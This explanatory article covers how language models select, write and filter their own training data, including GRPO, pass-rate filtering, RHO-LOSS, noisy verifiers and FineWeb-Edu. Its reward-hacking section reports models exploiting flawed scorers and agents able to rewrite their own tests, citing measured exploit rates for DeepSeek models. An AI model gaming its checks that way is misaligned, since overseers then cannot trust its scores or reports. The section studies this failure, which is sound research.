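# Models that choose their own training data and settings

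## What a model decides when it chooses its own training

Training a machine-learning model requires choosing which examples it learns from, in what order, whether to write new ones, and what training settings to use. Engineers have traditionally made these choices by hand or with simple rules, but in a growing number of systems a model makes some of them. It may score web pages for a training set, write practice problems, or run short experiments to find better settings. Researchers discuss many of these systems under the name self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines this as learning in which a model repeatedly improves its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The definition allows teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside help, as long as the process runs without people once someone has started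 it.

How much the model decides varies widely between systems. In the simplest, a program calculates a number from the model, such as how badly it predicts a given sentence, and uses that number to choose training examples. In the most elaborate, an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files over many steps) plans and launches a training run.

### How a model learns

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large collection of numbers called weights. Training searches for good values of these weights. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model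 gave to the correct token. This loss is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

The program then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. One gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

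Training repeats the step many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the number of mistakes. Counting mistakes therefore doesn't show which way to move the weights, so training needs a smoother measure, such as the logarithm. The choice of examples matters because the slopes are close to zero when the model already gives the right token a probability near one, and such an example changes almost nothing.

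Developers train language models in two broad phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of raw text. Post-training turns the result into a useful assistant or problem solver. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and other topics. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

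Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts with good responses, and the loss is again the next-token loss. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Post-training also includes preference tuning. In this method, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the main model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

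The learning rate in the formula above and the number of passes over the data are hyperparameters, settings of the training process that training itself does not learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, lists these settings for one training stage: a learning rate of 0.000001, a batch size of 1,024, a maximum answer length of 1,024, 64 sampled answers per question, and a coefficient of 0.04 on a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. No general theory supplies such values. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Klein, Seeger and Archambeau, 2021) calls the search for them a nested problem, because testing one combination means training and checking a whole model. Searching by hand becomes infeasible when there are many settings, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) observes, and this is much of the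 reason to automate the search.

Settings need to be checked on data that wasn't used for training. A search that judged settings by the loss on the training examples would keep favouring models with enough capacity to fit those examples. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives this problem as the reason for splitting the data three ways. Practitioners use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between settings, and the test set for held-out evaluation, which is a test on data used neither for training nor for choosing between training options. They need the test set because a long search also fits the validation set, and the best validation score among a thousand runs is partly due to luck.

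### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires someone to supply good ones. In the version that now dominates work on mathematics and code, the score comes from a verifier, a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's function against unit tests, which compare its outputs with known results.

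Training then goes through the same problems repeatedly. Each time, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a gradient step makes the successful attempts more probable. According to Lambert, supervised instruction tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while this kind of reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands. The model also improves on questions outside the training set and in some other domains.

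How far should one correct attempt move the weights? Success on a problem that the model nearly always solves carries little news, while success on one that it usually fails deserves a stronger push. An older method, PPO, trained another network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward, and used the prediction as a baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at one problem and takes the group's own average as the baseline. Each attempt receives an advantage:

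advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and the drift from the starting model.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight pass, or none do, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes no reward signal in that round. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a way to reuse attempts in GRPO, traces this weakness to problems that are too simple or too hard and to attempts that are too alike.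 DAPO, another modification of GRPO, discards groups of attempts with identical rewards.

The original GRPO used scores from a reward model, though the method works equally well with a verifier that scores each answer one or zero. With about 144,000 training questions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. *OR Else* (2026) recounts how DeepSeek later applied group-relative training at larger scale in its reasoning model R1.

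According to Lambert, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates on problems where nearly all attempts have the same outcome, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division to correct this. Removing it also weakens the signal from hard problems with a single success. The formula therefore determines how heavily each problem counts even before a model is allowed to choose the problems.

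### Four decisions to hand over

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of data as a rule that sets the probability of drawing each available example at every training step. Selecting examples means giving some a probability of zero and the rest an equal probability. A finer rule can give every example its own probability. Ordering examples, which produces a curriculum, means changing these probabilities as training proceeds. A curriculum need not run from easy to hard. One method that Xu and colleagues review favours examples on which the model is most uncertain, and another favours problems of intermediate difficulty.

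When a model selects or orders training data, it works with examples already in the pool. A model can also write new examples, such as questions, worked answers or rewritten documents. This gives the model much more control, because the answer attached to a new question may be a pseudo-label, an answer that a model produced and that training treats as correct. A data gate, a rule that decides which model-written problems enter the training pool, can then select among the new examples. A model can also set hyperparameters, which changes how each gradient step uses the data but not the data itself.

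Some mistakes in these decisions are easier to detect than others. A learning rate that is far too high is usually easy to notice because the loss rises. A poor selection from existing text wastes computation, but the examples still come from outside the loop. A wrong pseudo-label is harder to detect because the training program treats it exactly as it would a correct one.

### Which model is "itself"?

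Strictly, a model chooses its own training only when the weights that make the decision are the weights being trained. Selecting data by a model's own loss or pass rate (the share of its attempts marked correct) fits this definition if the program measures it on the current model. Absolute Zero, where one model writes coding problems and solves them, and SEAL, where a model writes its own fine-tuning data and settings, also fit. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same weights answer open-ended prompts and grade the answers, and the grades are used to train the next version.

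In a looser sense, a model chooses its own training when an earlier or sibling model makes the decision. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for pretraining, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated pages for educational value, and a classifier learned from its ratings to score the rest. The pages are used to train new models, so Yang and colleagues use "self" very loosely when they treat the project as a step towards self-improvement. R-Zero is closer to the strict meaning because it starts from two copies of one base model and trains them separately, one to write problems and the other to answer them.

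An agent may also train a different model. In autoresearch, an agent tunes the training settings of a small language model. In PostTrainBench, agents carry out the whole post-training of a given pretrained model and make all four decisions themselves. The agent's own weights stay fixed, so a successful run does not by itself produce a better agent.

These differences determine which errors the parts of a loop share. When the same weights are used both to answer and to judge, a gap in the model's knowledge affects both jobs. A separate scorer will have somewhat different gaps, but Xu and colleagues point out that its measure of quality may not match what the model being trained needs. Scores computed from that model's current weights fit it better but go out of date sooner, because every gradient step changes the weights.

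### Where the signal comes from

Any system in which a model chooses its own training needs a signal that separates good choices from bad ones. The main questions about each system are what supplies that signal and whether the model's own errors can affect it.

A tutor who sets and marks exercises, then keeps those that seem to work best, might wrongly believe that 1 is a prime number. The tutor would then mark 78 as the correct sum of the primes below 20, and 77 as wrong. After a few weeks, pupils would have learnt which answers earn marks, scores would have risen, and the tutor would conclude that the exercises on primes were among the best. Somebody else's answer key would reveal the mistake on the first day, but setting more of these exercises or choosing them more carefully would not help, because the tutor relies on the same belief to write, mark and choose them.

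A verifier serves the same purpose as that answer key. If a model writes a short program as a problem and a computer runs it to get the answer, the model's mistaken belief about the output won't be used as the correct answer, although the model may still write trivial or pointless problems. A self-consistency reward, by contrast, goes to whichever answer agrees with the model's other attempts, so a mistake that most of the attempts share receives the full reward.

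The pupils who write 78 are a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, minus the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that maximise the proxy but lower the true objective. This definition does not require an intention to cheat. The two quantities tend to rise together early in training and diverge later, when optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that the evaluator has rarely processed.

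Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. A model that exploits its reward can do well on new examples too, because the measure itself is flawed, so new data alone will not expose the problem. A held-out evaluation of a model that chooses its own training therefore needs a separate grader as well as separate questions.

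Researchers disagree about how far verifiers avoid this problem. Lambert writes that most setups for mathematics and code go without a learned reward model because models in these domains are robust to over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues are less confident, because a check on the final answer ignores the steps, so a correct guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a valid derivation, and an agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, its sibling after reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This result covers one model family under one protocol, and the survey treats it as only suggestive. Lambert's confidence seems reasonable for a maths problem with a fixed answer, but it is harder to extend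 to agents that can alter the environment in which the check runs.

Even an independent test can mislead a loop that relies on small score differences. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most post-training evaluations with an unchanged evaluation setup. A loop that keeps every change that raises the score by half a point may therefore keep a fair number that only appear to help. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can also make scores misleading. The Tülu 3 team found that NuminaMath, a popular open training set, overlapped with the MATH benchmark.

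In some experiments, benchmark scores improved after reinforcement learning on random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the quality of the signal cannot explain the improvement. Lambert's explanation is that the base models had already been trained on data very close to the benchmarks. He considers this contamination a substantial confounder in many early studies built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. When such a model trains itself, a higher score is weak evidence that the training signal helped unless there is a second run with random rewards for comparison.

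## Picking examples by the model's own loss or success rate

Scores computed from a model's current weights, such as its loss on an example, take little compute and change as the model improves. They are also ambiguous, since a high loss can mean either that the model hasn't yet learned something useful or that the example has a wrong label that it shouldn't learn. Much of the research on this kind of selection tries to distinguish these two cases.

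### Easy examples first

In early work on ordering training data, people chose the order. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009) defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that starts with easy examples. The weight of each example can only rise, the variety of the data must increase, and training ends on the full dataset. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to classify images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. With at most 256 passes over the data, the best results came from switching after 128 passes, the latest switch tried. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples from the easy set do not explain the gain.

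Bengio and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next word in Wikipedia. The first pass skipped any stretch of text with a word outside the 5,000 most common, and each later pass added 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The final error, measured as the average logarithm of the correct word's rank, was 2.78 with this curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant difference.

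In both experiments the researchers decided what counted as easy and when to move on. They suggested that a learner could set its own pace by focusing on examples "neither too easy nor too hard", which is close to what pass-rate filters do today.

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, used the model's own loss to decide which examples were easy. Their method learns the weights w together with a switch vᵢ for each example, which is 1 if the example takes part in the current round and 0 if it does not. It minimises

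r(w) + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − (1/K) Σ vᵢ

Here fᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, r(w) is a penalty that discourages extreme weights, and K is a positive number that falls during training. The last term subtracts 1/K for each example that stays in. Without it, switching off every example would minimize the objective.

If w is held fixed, example i contributes vᵢ × (fᵢ − 1/K) to the total. Including the example lowers the total if its loss is below 1/K and raises it if its loss is above 1/K, so the best choice is to keep exactly the examples with a loss below 1/K. The program alternates between choosing examples and fitting the weights to them. It divides K by 1.3 at each iteration, which raises the threshold by 30%, until every example is included. If K starts at 2, the threshold is 0.5. With a logarithmic loss, this admits examples whose correct answer has a probability above about 0.61. One iteration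 later, the threshold is 0.65 and the required probability is about 0.52.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on models with hidden variables, such as the unknown position of a pattern in a DNA sequence. It reached a significantly better value of the training objective than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40 experiments on deciding which noun phrases refer to the same thing, and a significantly worse value in one. On DNA data for five proteins, test error changed little for four and fell from 35.4% to 30.8% for the fifth, where the standard algorithm had found a poor solution. Average training time on the DNA data rose from 824 to 1,287 seconds.

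*Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) criticised the approach because it cannot use prior knowledge about the examples, which makes it prone to overfitting. The approach also wastes computation, because the threshold keeps every example the model already predicts well.

### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Several methods avoided this waste by choosing the examples with the highest loss, but this can fail badly when some labels are wrong. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the original labels, high-loss selection reached 90% accuracy and random order 87%. The researchers then switched labels at random with a probability of 10%. Random order still reached 85%, but high-loss selection fell to 28% because it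 picked examples with corrupted labels far more often than chance would.

Their alternative is reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. Before the main run, a small model trains on held-out data and the program records its loss on every training example. During the main run, each candidate gets the score

score = loss under the current model − loss under the model trained on held-out data

The program draws a large random batch, scores all of it, and in most of the experiments trains on the top tenth. Some invented losses show the effect:

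| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Wrong label | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Learnable, not yet learned | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

An example that the model has already learned scores low because its current loss is small. A randomly wrong label has a high current loss, but other data don't help predict it, so the held-out model's loss is also high and subtracting it leaves a low score. An example that the model has not yet learned scores high when the held-out model predicts it well without having trained on it, which means that similar data contain the pattern. Outliers score lower because the held-out data contain few examples like them.

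The subtraction approximates a more exact method, which chooses the example that would most reduce the loss on the held-out set. By Bayes' rule, that reduction equals the example's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on both the held-out data and everything used so far. Mindermann and colleagues replaced the second model with a small one trained once, on held-out data only. On a set of handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with a near-exact one. The approximation is loose, but it worked well in practice.

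The main experiment with RHO-LOSS used Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing images from the web in 14 classes, many with wrong labels. The small model that guides the selection trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62% accuracy. ResNet-50, a common image network, took 30 passes to reach 69% accuracy with random order and 2 passes with RHO-LOSS. Its final accuracy was 70% with random order, 72% with RHO-LOSS and 65% with high-loss selection. Across five network designs, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random order.

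The saving in computation was smaller, because scoring ten candidates for every one used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself. Training ResNet-50 took 2.7 times less computation than with random order, including the computation for the small model. Spare machines can do the scoring in parallel, so the saving in time can be larger than the saving in computation.

The subtraction filters out wrong labels only if they are unpredictable. If a website labels every cardigan as a jumper, the held-out data will contain the same mistake and the small model will learn it. These cardigans will then look learnable, and RHO-LOSS would select them until the main model makes the mistake too.

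A simpler approach is to keep examples with a middling loss. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Li, Song and Wang, 2026) does this for models that forecast quantities such as traffic or temperature. A fixed reference model scores each stretch of data once, before training. The stretches with the lowest loss are mostly repetitive, while those with the highest loss mix rare useful patterns with unpredictable noise. The method discards both groups, without trying to separate the useful patterns from the noise. Models trained on the remaining data still forecast better than models trained on everything. Scores from a small reference model also worked for larger models when both had high losses on the same data, although Xu and colleagues consider the evidence for such transfer between model sizes to be limited in language modelling.

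### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the usual measure of difficulty is the pass rate. GRPO already samples a group of attempts at each problem, so an estimate comes free for any problem that the program tries. A reward r that is either 0 or 1 equals its own square. If the pass rate is p, the average of r² is therefore also p, and the variance of the reward is

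average of r² − (average of r)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

| Correct attempts out of eight | Pass rate p | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

If a problem has pass rate p, the probability that one of two independent attempts passes and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), or twice the variance. GRPO learns from such differences, which are most common when the pass rate is one half. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the emphasis on these problems. The average size of an advantage is then 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at four correct attempts out of eight and 0.66 at one out of eight.

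Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a more formal argument in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the starting model is from the best model that training could reach under a penalty on drift with strength β. For a problem with pass rate p, this divergence equals ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. They state that it is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest when p is one half.

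The lower bound does not always hold. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, below the bound of 0.125. The variance is the leading term only when β is large, and the paper's more general version of the result includes an error term. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the exact formula gives a distance of 11.8 for four correct attempts out of eight and 19.8 for one out of eight, so the harder problem ranks higher. The argument for choosing problems of middling difficulty therefore depends on the contrast between attempts and on experiments.

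For their main experiment, Bae and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 1,100 worked solutions and then applied GRPO to mathematics problems. At each step the program takes problems from a queue, samples 16 attempts at each, and keeps a problem only if its pass rate falls within a chosen band. It continues until it has 16 problems, so filtering doesn't shrink the batch. The researchers compared this online filter with filters that measured difficulty once, before training. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

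| Selection of problems | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.2 |
| No filter | 26.3 |
| Filter before training, difficulty measured on the starting model | 26.3 |
| Filter before training, difficulty measured on a separate 7B model | 28.4 |
| Online, dropping only pass rates of 0 and 1 | 27.3 |
| Online, keeping 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Online, keeping 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
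| Online, dropping only easy or only hard problems | 23.8 to 25.9 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper also highlights a 10-point gain for the smaller model on AIME, a set of competition problems. The smaller model's AIME scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, or one question in thirty, so the averages are better evidence than this gain of three questions.

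The poor results of one-sided filters are harder to explain. Dropping only the problems with a pass rate of zero lowered the average from 26.3% to 24.9%, even though these problems give no reward signal and replacing them with others ought to do no harm. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance between reinforcing successes and penalising failures. Variation between runs could also explain a difference of this size.

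Measuring difficulty throughout training, rather than once at the start, lets the selection adapt as the model improves. As training went on, the problems selected with the 0.2 to 0.8 band became steadily harder for the starting model, while the model in training still had an average pass rate of about one half on them. Filtering also wastes computation, because the program throws away attempts at rejected problems. Training with the narrowest band beat the best validation result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many updates, but it needed so many extra attempts that total training time could be longer.

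*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to tasks without a right-or-wrong check. One model writes tasks, another answers them, and a third scores the answers on a continuous scale. The system keeps the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation, which Chu and colleagues justify with the bound from Bae and colleagues. It beat earlier self-training methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on other tasks, but it also retrains the scoring model, so these gains don't isolate the effect of task selection. A task's scores may also vary widely because the scoring model is inconsistent on that task.

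### When the answer key is wrong

Pass rates depend on an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose the key gives 78 as the sum of the primes below 20, but the correct answer is 77. In three of eight attempts, the model counts 1 as a prime and answers 78. In the other five, it answers 77. The measured pass rate is 0.375 and the variance is 0.23, so the problem looks ideal. Each wrong attempt receives an advantage of +1.29 and each correct one receives −0.77.

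Training now makes the wrong answer, 78, more likely. The measured pass rate rises towards one half, where the variance is highest. A filter that keeps problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 drops this one as too easy only after the model gives the wrong answer more than 70% of the time. If the key had contained a misprint that no attempt matched, the pass rate would have been zero and the problem would only have wasted some attempts. The harmful errors in a key are the ones the model sometimes makes too, and these are probably common slips.

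*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested whether improved training algorithms protect against labels confirmed to be wrong. It compared plain GRPO with five alternatives, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO. On three benchmarks, none of the five did noticeably better than GRPO trained on the same faulty data, and all did worse than training on clean data. On AIME, the runs with faulty labels showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the clean run kept improving. DAPO's result fits the example of the primes, since its filter removes a faulty problem only when all attempts match the answer key or none do.

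*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition under which an unreliable verifier reverses learning. It defines J as the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. When J is above zero, errors in the reward mainly slow learning, but when it is below zero, they drive the model towards wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors in the reward reproduced the boundary at zero.

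An average over many problems can hide the damage, although this seems more reassuring than the results with faulty labels. In the primes example, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts every wrong one, so J is −1 for that problem. If a tenth of the problems in a dataset have answer keys that cause this, J is still positive overall. Training on that dataset can raise the average score while teaching the model wrong answers on that tenth.

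Some remedies adjust the reward for the verifier's error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections. The first makes the adjusted reward equal the true reward on average. For example, if a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the adjusted reward is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. The second needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, which an appeals mechanism estimates during training, and it was more stable when errors were frequent. Both improved reasoning in the paper's tests. But an overall error rate can't identify which answer keys are wrong, so the corrections suit a verifier that errs more or less at random better than an answer key that is always wrong on the same problem.

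Older methods for handling wrong labels in classification are hard to apply to reasoning. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that some of them estimate how often one label replaces another. This requires a fixed list of labels, but a wrong answer to a maths problem can be almost anything. The paper adds that examples with a small loss are not necessarily beneficial in this kind of training, so the self-paced rule doesn't reliably protect against wrong labels either.

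When a model fails every attempt at a problem, its wrong answers can help show whether the problem is too hard or the answer key is wrong. If the problem is too hard, the wrong answers will often differ from one another. If all eight attempts give 77 and the key has 78, that agreement is a reason for a person or an independent program to check the key. The key may still be right, because a model can repeat the same mistake eight times.

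### Examples that drop out of training

A filter applied once before training permanently removes the problems it rejects, including some that the model could have solved later. The measured pass rate is also uncertain. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and all sixteen attempts 19% of the time. Removing every problem with a measured pass rate of zero therefore discards many hard but solvable problems, and no one can detect this from the model's later scores on the remaining problems.

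Online filters can avoid this. Bae and colleagues sort the queue by how often the program has tried each problem, so a rejected problem comes up again after the others. RHO-LOSS reshuffles the whole dataset at every pass, so it can return to examples that the model has forgotten. Even so, an example can stay in the pool and never be selected.

Rare kinds of data are most at risk of this. Li and colleagues rank examples separately within each source dataset, because a single ranking could remove most of a source with unusually high or low losses. Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on a set of photographs in which a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the images. It chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. They warn that the method could either favour minority groups, because a model learns the majority sooner, or neglect them, because they affect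 the held-out loss less. They suggest investigating whether unbiased held-out data could correct this, since the held-out set determines which examples count as worth learning.

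## Language models rating web pages for pretraining: FineWeb-Edu

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and much of the web is advertising, menus and repeated text. Developers first cleaned web data with simple rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation. Many now also have a language model rate pages against a written description of quality. Unlike loss scores, these ratings do not depend on the model being trained, so developers can reuse one set of ratings to select data for many later models.

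### From a rubric to a dataset

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, established this approach. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb-Edu is the subset that scores well for educational value.

The researchers took 460,000 random pages from one snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate each from 0 to 5. Llama added up points using criteria in the prompt, and wrote a short justification before giving each score. A page earns the first point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns the third if it is coherent and introduces key ideas from a school curriculum. It earns the fifth if it is outstanding teaching material with nothing too complex for young pupils. The researchers focused the prompt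 on school-level knowledge so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

A much smaller program then scored the rest. An embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression was trained on 410,000 of the rated pages to predict Llama's rating from those numbers. On the other 50,000, the program reached an F1 score of 82% at separating pages rated 3 or more from the rest. F1 combines the share of pages the program selected that Llama had also rated 3 or more with the share of all pages Llama rated 3 or more that the program selected. The score measures agreement with Llama, so it doesn't measure how well Llama's ratings identify good teaching material.

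Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. Penedo and colleagues dropped every page with a rounded score below 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. They chose 3 after training small models on data filtered at different thresholds, because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with performance on other benchmarks. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered version of FineWeb.

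The main comparison, in 2024, used models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from a different dataset. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU. The FineWeb-Edu model needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of a model trained on Matrix, the next-best dataset on that test.

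These benchmarks were the main outside check on Llama's ratings, but the researchers had also used them to choose the threshold, so the evaluation was not fully held out.

### Different definitions of quality

Other filters use a language model in a similar way but define quality differently. AskLLM, a method from *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024), prompts a model to judge whether a document is useful for pretraining, without defining "useful". *QuRating* (2024) has a model choose which of two texts has better writing style, contains more facts and trivia, has more educational value, or requires more expertise, and produces a separate score for each criterion. Selecting by writing style made the trained model better at predicting text, but Xu and colleagues report that it hardly improved results on other tasks compared with random selection.

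DCLM filters pages without a written rubric. It trains a classifier to distinguish a small curated set from ordinary web text, then keeps the pages that most resemble the curated set. That set combines answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with OpenHermes, a collection of synthetic data for training assistants. Models can therefore influence this filter too, by writing some of the text it is trained on instead of rating pages.

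In these methods, the model that makes the judgements is usually an earlier model or a sibling of the one being trained. In *TBDFILTERING*, for example, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate text for training Gemma 3 models, which are smaller siblings from the same company.

A rater's preferences can pass through several generations of models and reach some whose developers never used that rater. Penedo and colleagues note that Llama 3's private pretraining data had already gone through an educational filter trained on model-generated labels. Llama 3 then provided the ratings for FineWeb-Edu, which other developers used. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists FineWeb-Edu among the sources for its multilingual model.

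FineWeb-Edu uses ratings only to keep or drop existing text, and its rubric does not assess accuracy. A clear, well-organised page with false dates could earn full marks, and a model trained on it would learn those dates.

### What a quality classifier's score measures

Developers often assume that a filter like DCLM's finds web pages that resemble the curated set, and that they would train on the curated set itself if it were large enough. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested both assumptions. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and trains on equal numbers of curated and web pages, its score for a page is

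score = p(curated) ÷ (p(curated) + p(web))

where each p is the probability of finding such a page in that collection. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that encyclopaedia articles make up 4% of the curated set and 2% of the web, while worked solutions to exercises make up 1% and 0.1%. The articles score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and the solutions score 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. The filter prefers the solutions, although articles are four times as common in the curated set. Being unusual on the web counts as much as being common in the curated set.

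The experiments support this analysis. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on different top-scoring shares of a large web dataset, using several curated sets as references. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, although with mathematical web pages as the reference set, accuracy fell at the strictest settings. But as filtering became stricter, the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

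To explain this, the researchers divided one curated reference set into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom group, which most resembled ordinary web text. The filter therefore favoured some of the curated set over the rest, and the part it favoured was closer to the benchmark. A different method, designed to reproduce the whole curated set from web pages, gave a lower loss on a broad reference set but lower benchmark accuracy.

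Another experiment tested whether filtered data can beat the reference set when there is plenty of both. A classifier first selected the top 20% of the web data as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A second classifier, trained to recognise that set, then selected the top 1%. The model trained on the reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, and the one trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. This mainly shows that a strict filter beat a looser one. It is weaker evidence about human curation than it may seem, because a classifier had chosen the reference set too.

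Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality in a more general sense. Clean data pass the test if a model trained on them predicts dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text is easier to learn from. When the researchers made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed. Data with high classifier scores did not consistently pass when compared with lower-scoring data. The researchers conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject, and that filters are most valuable for removing bad text at scale.

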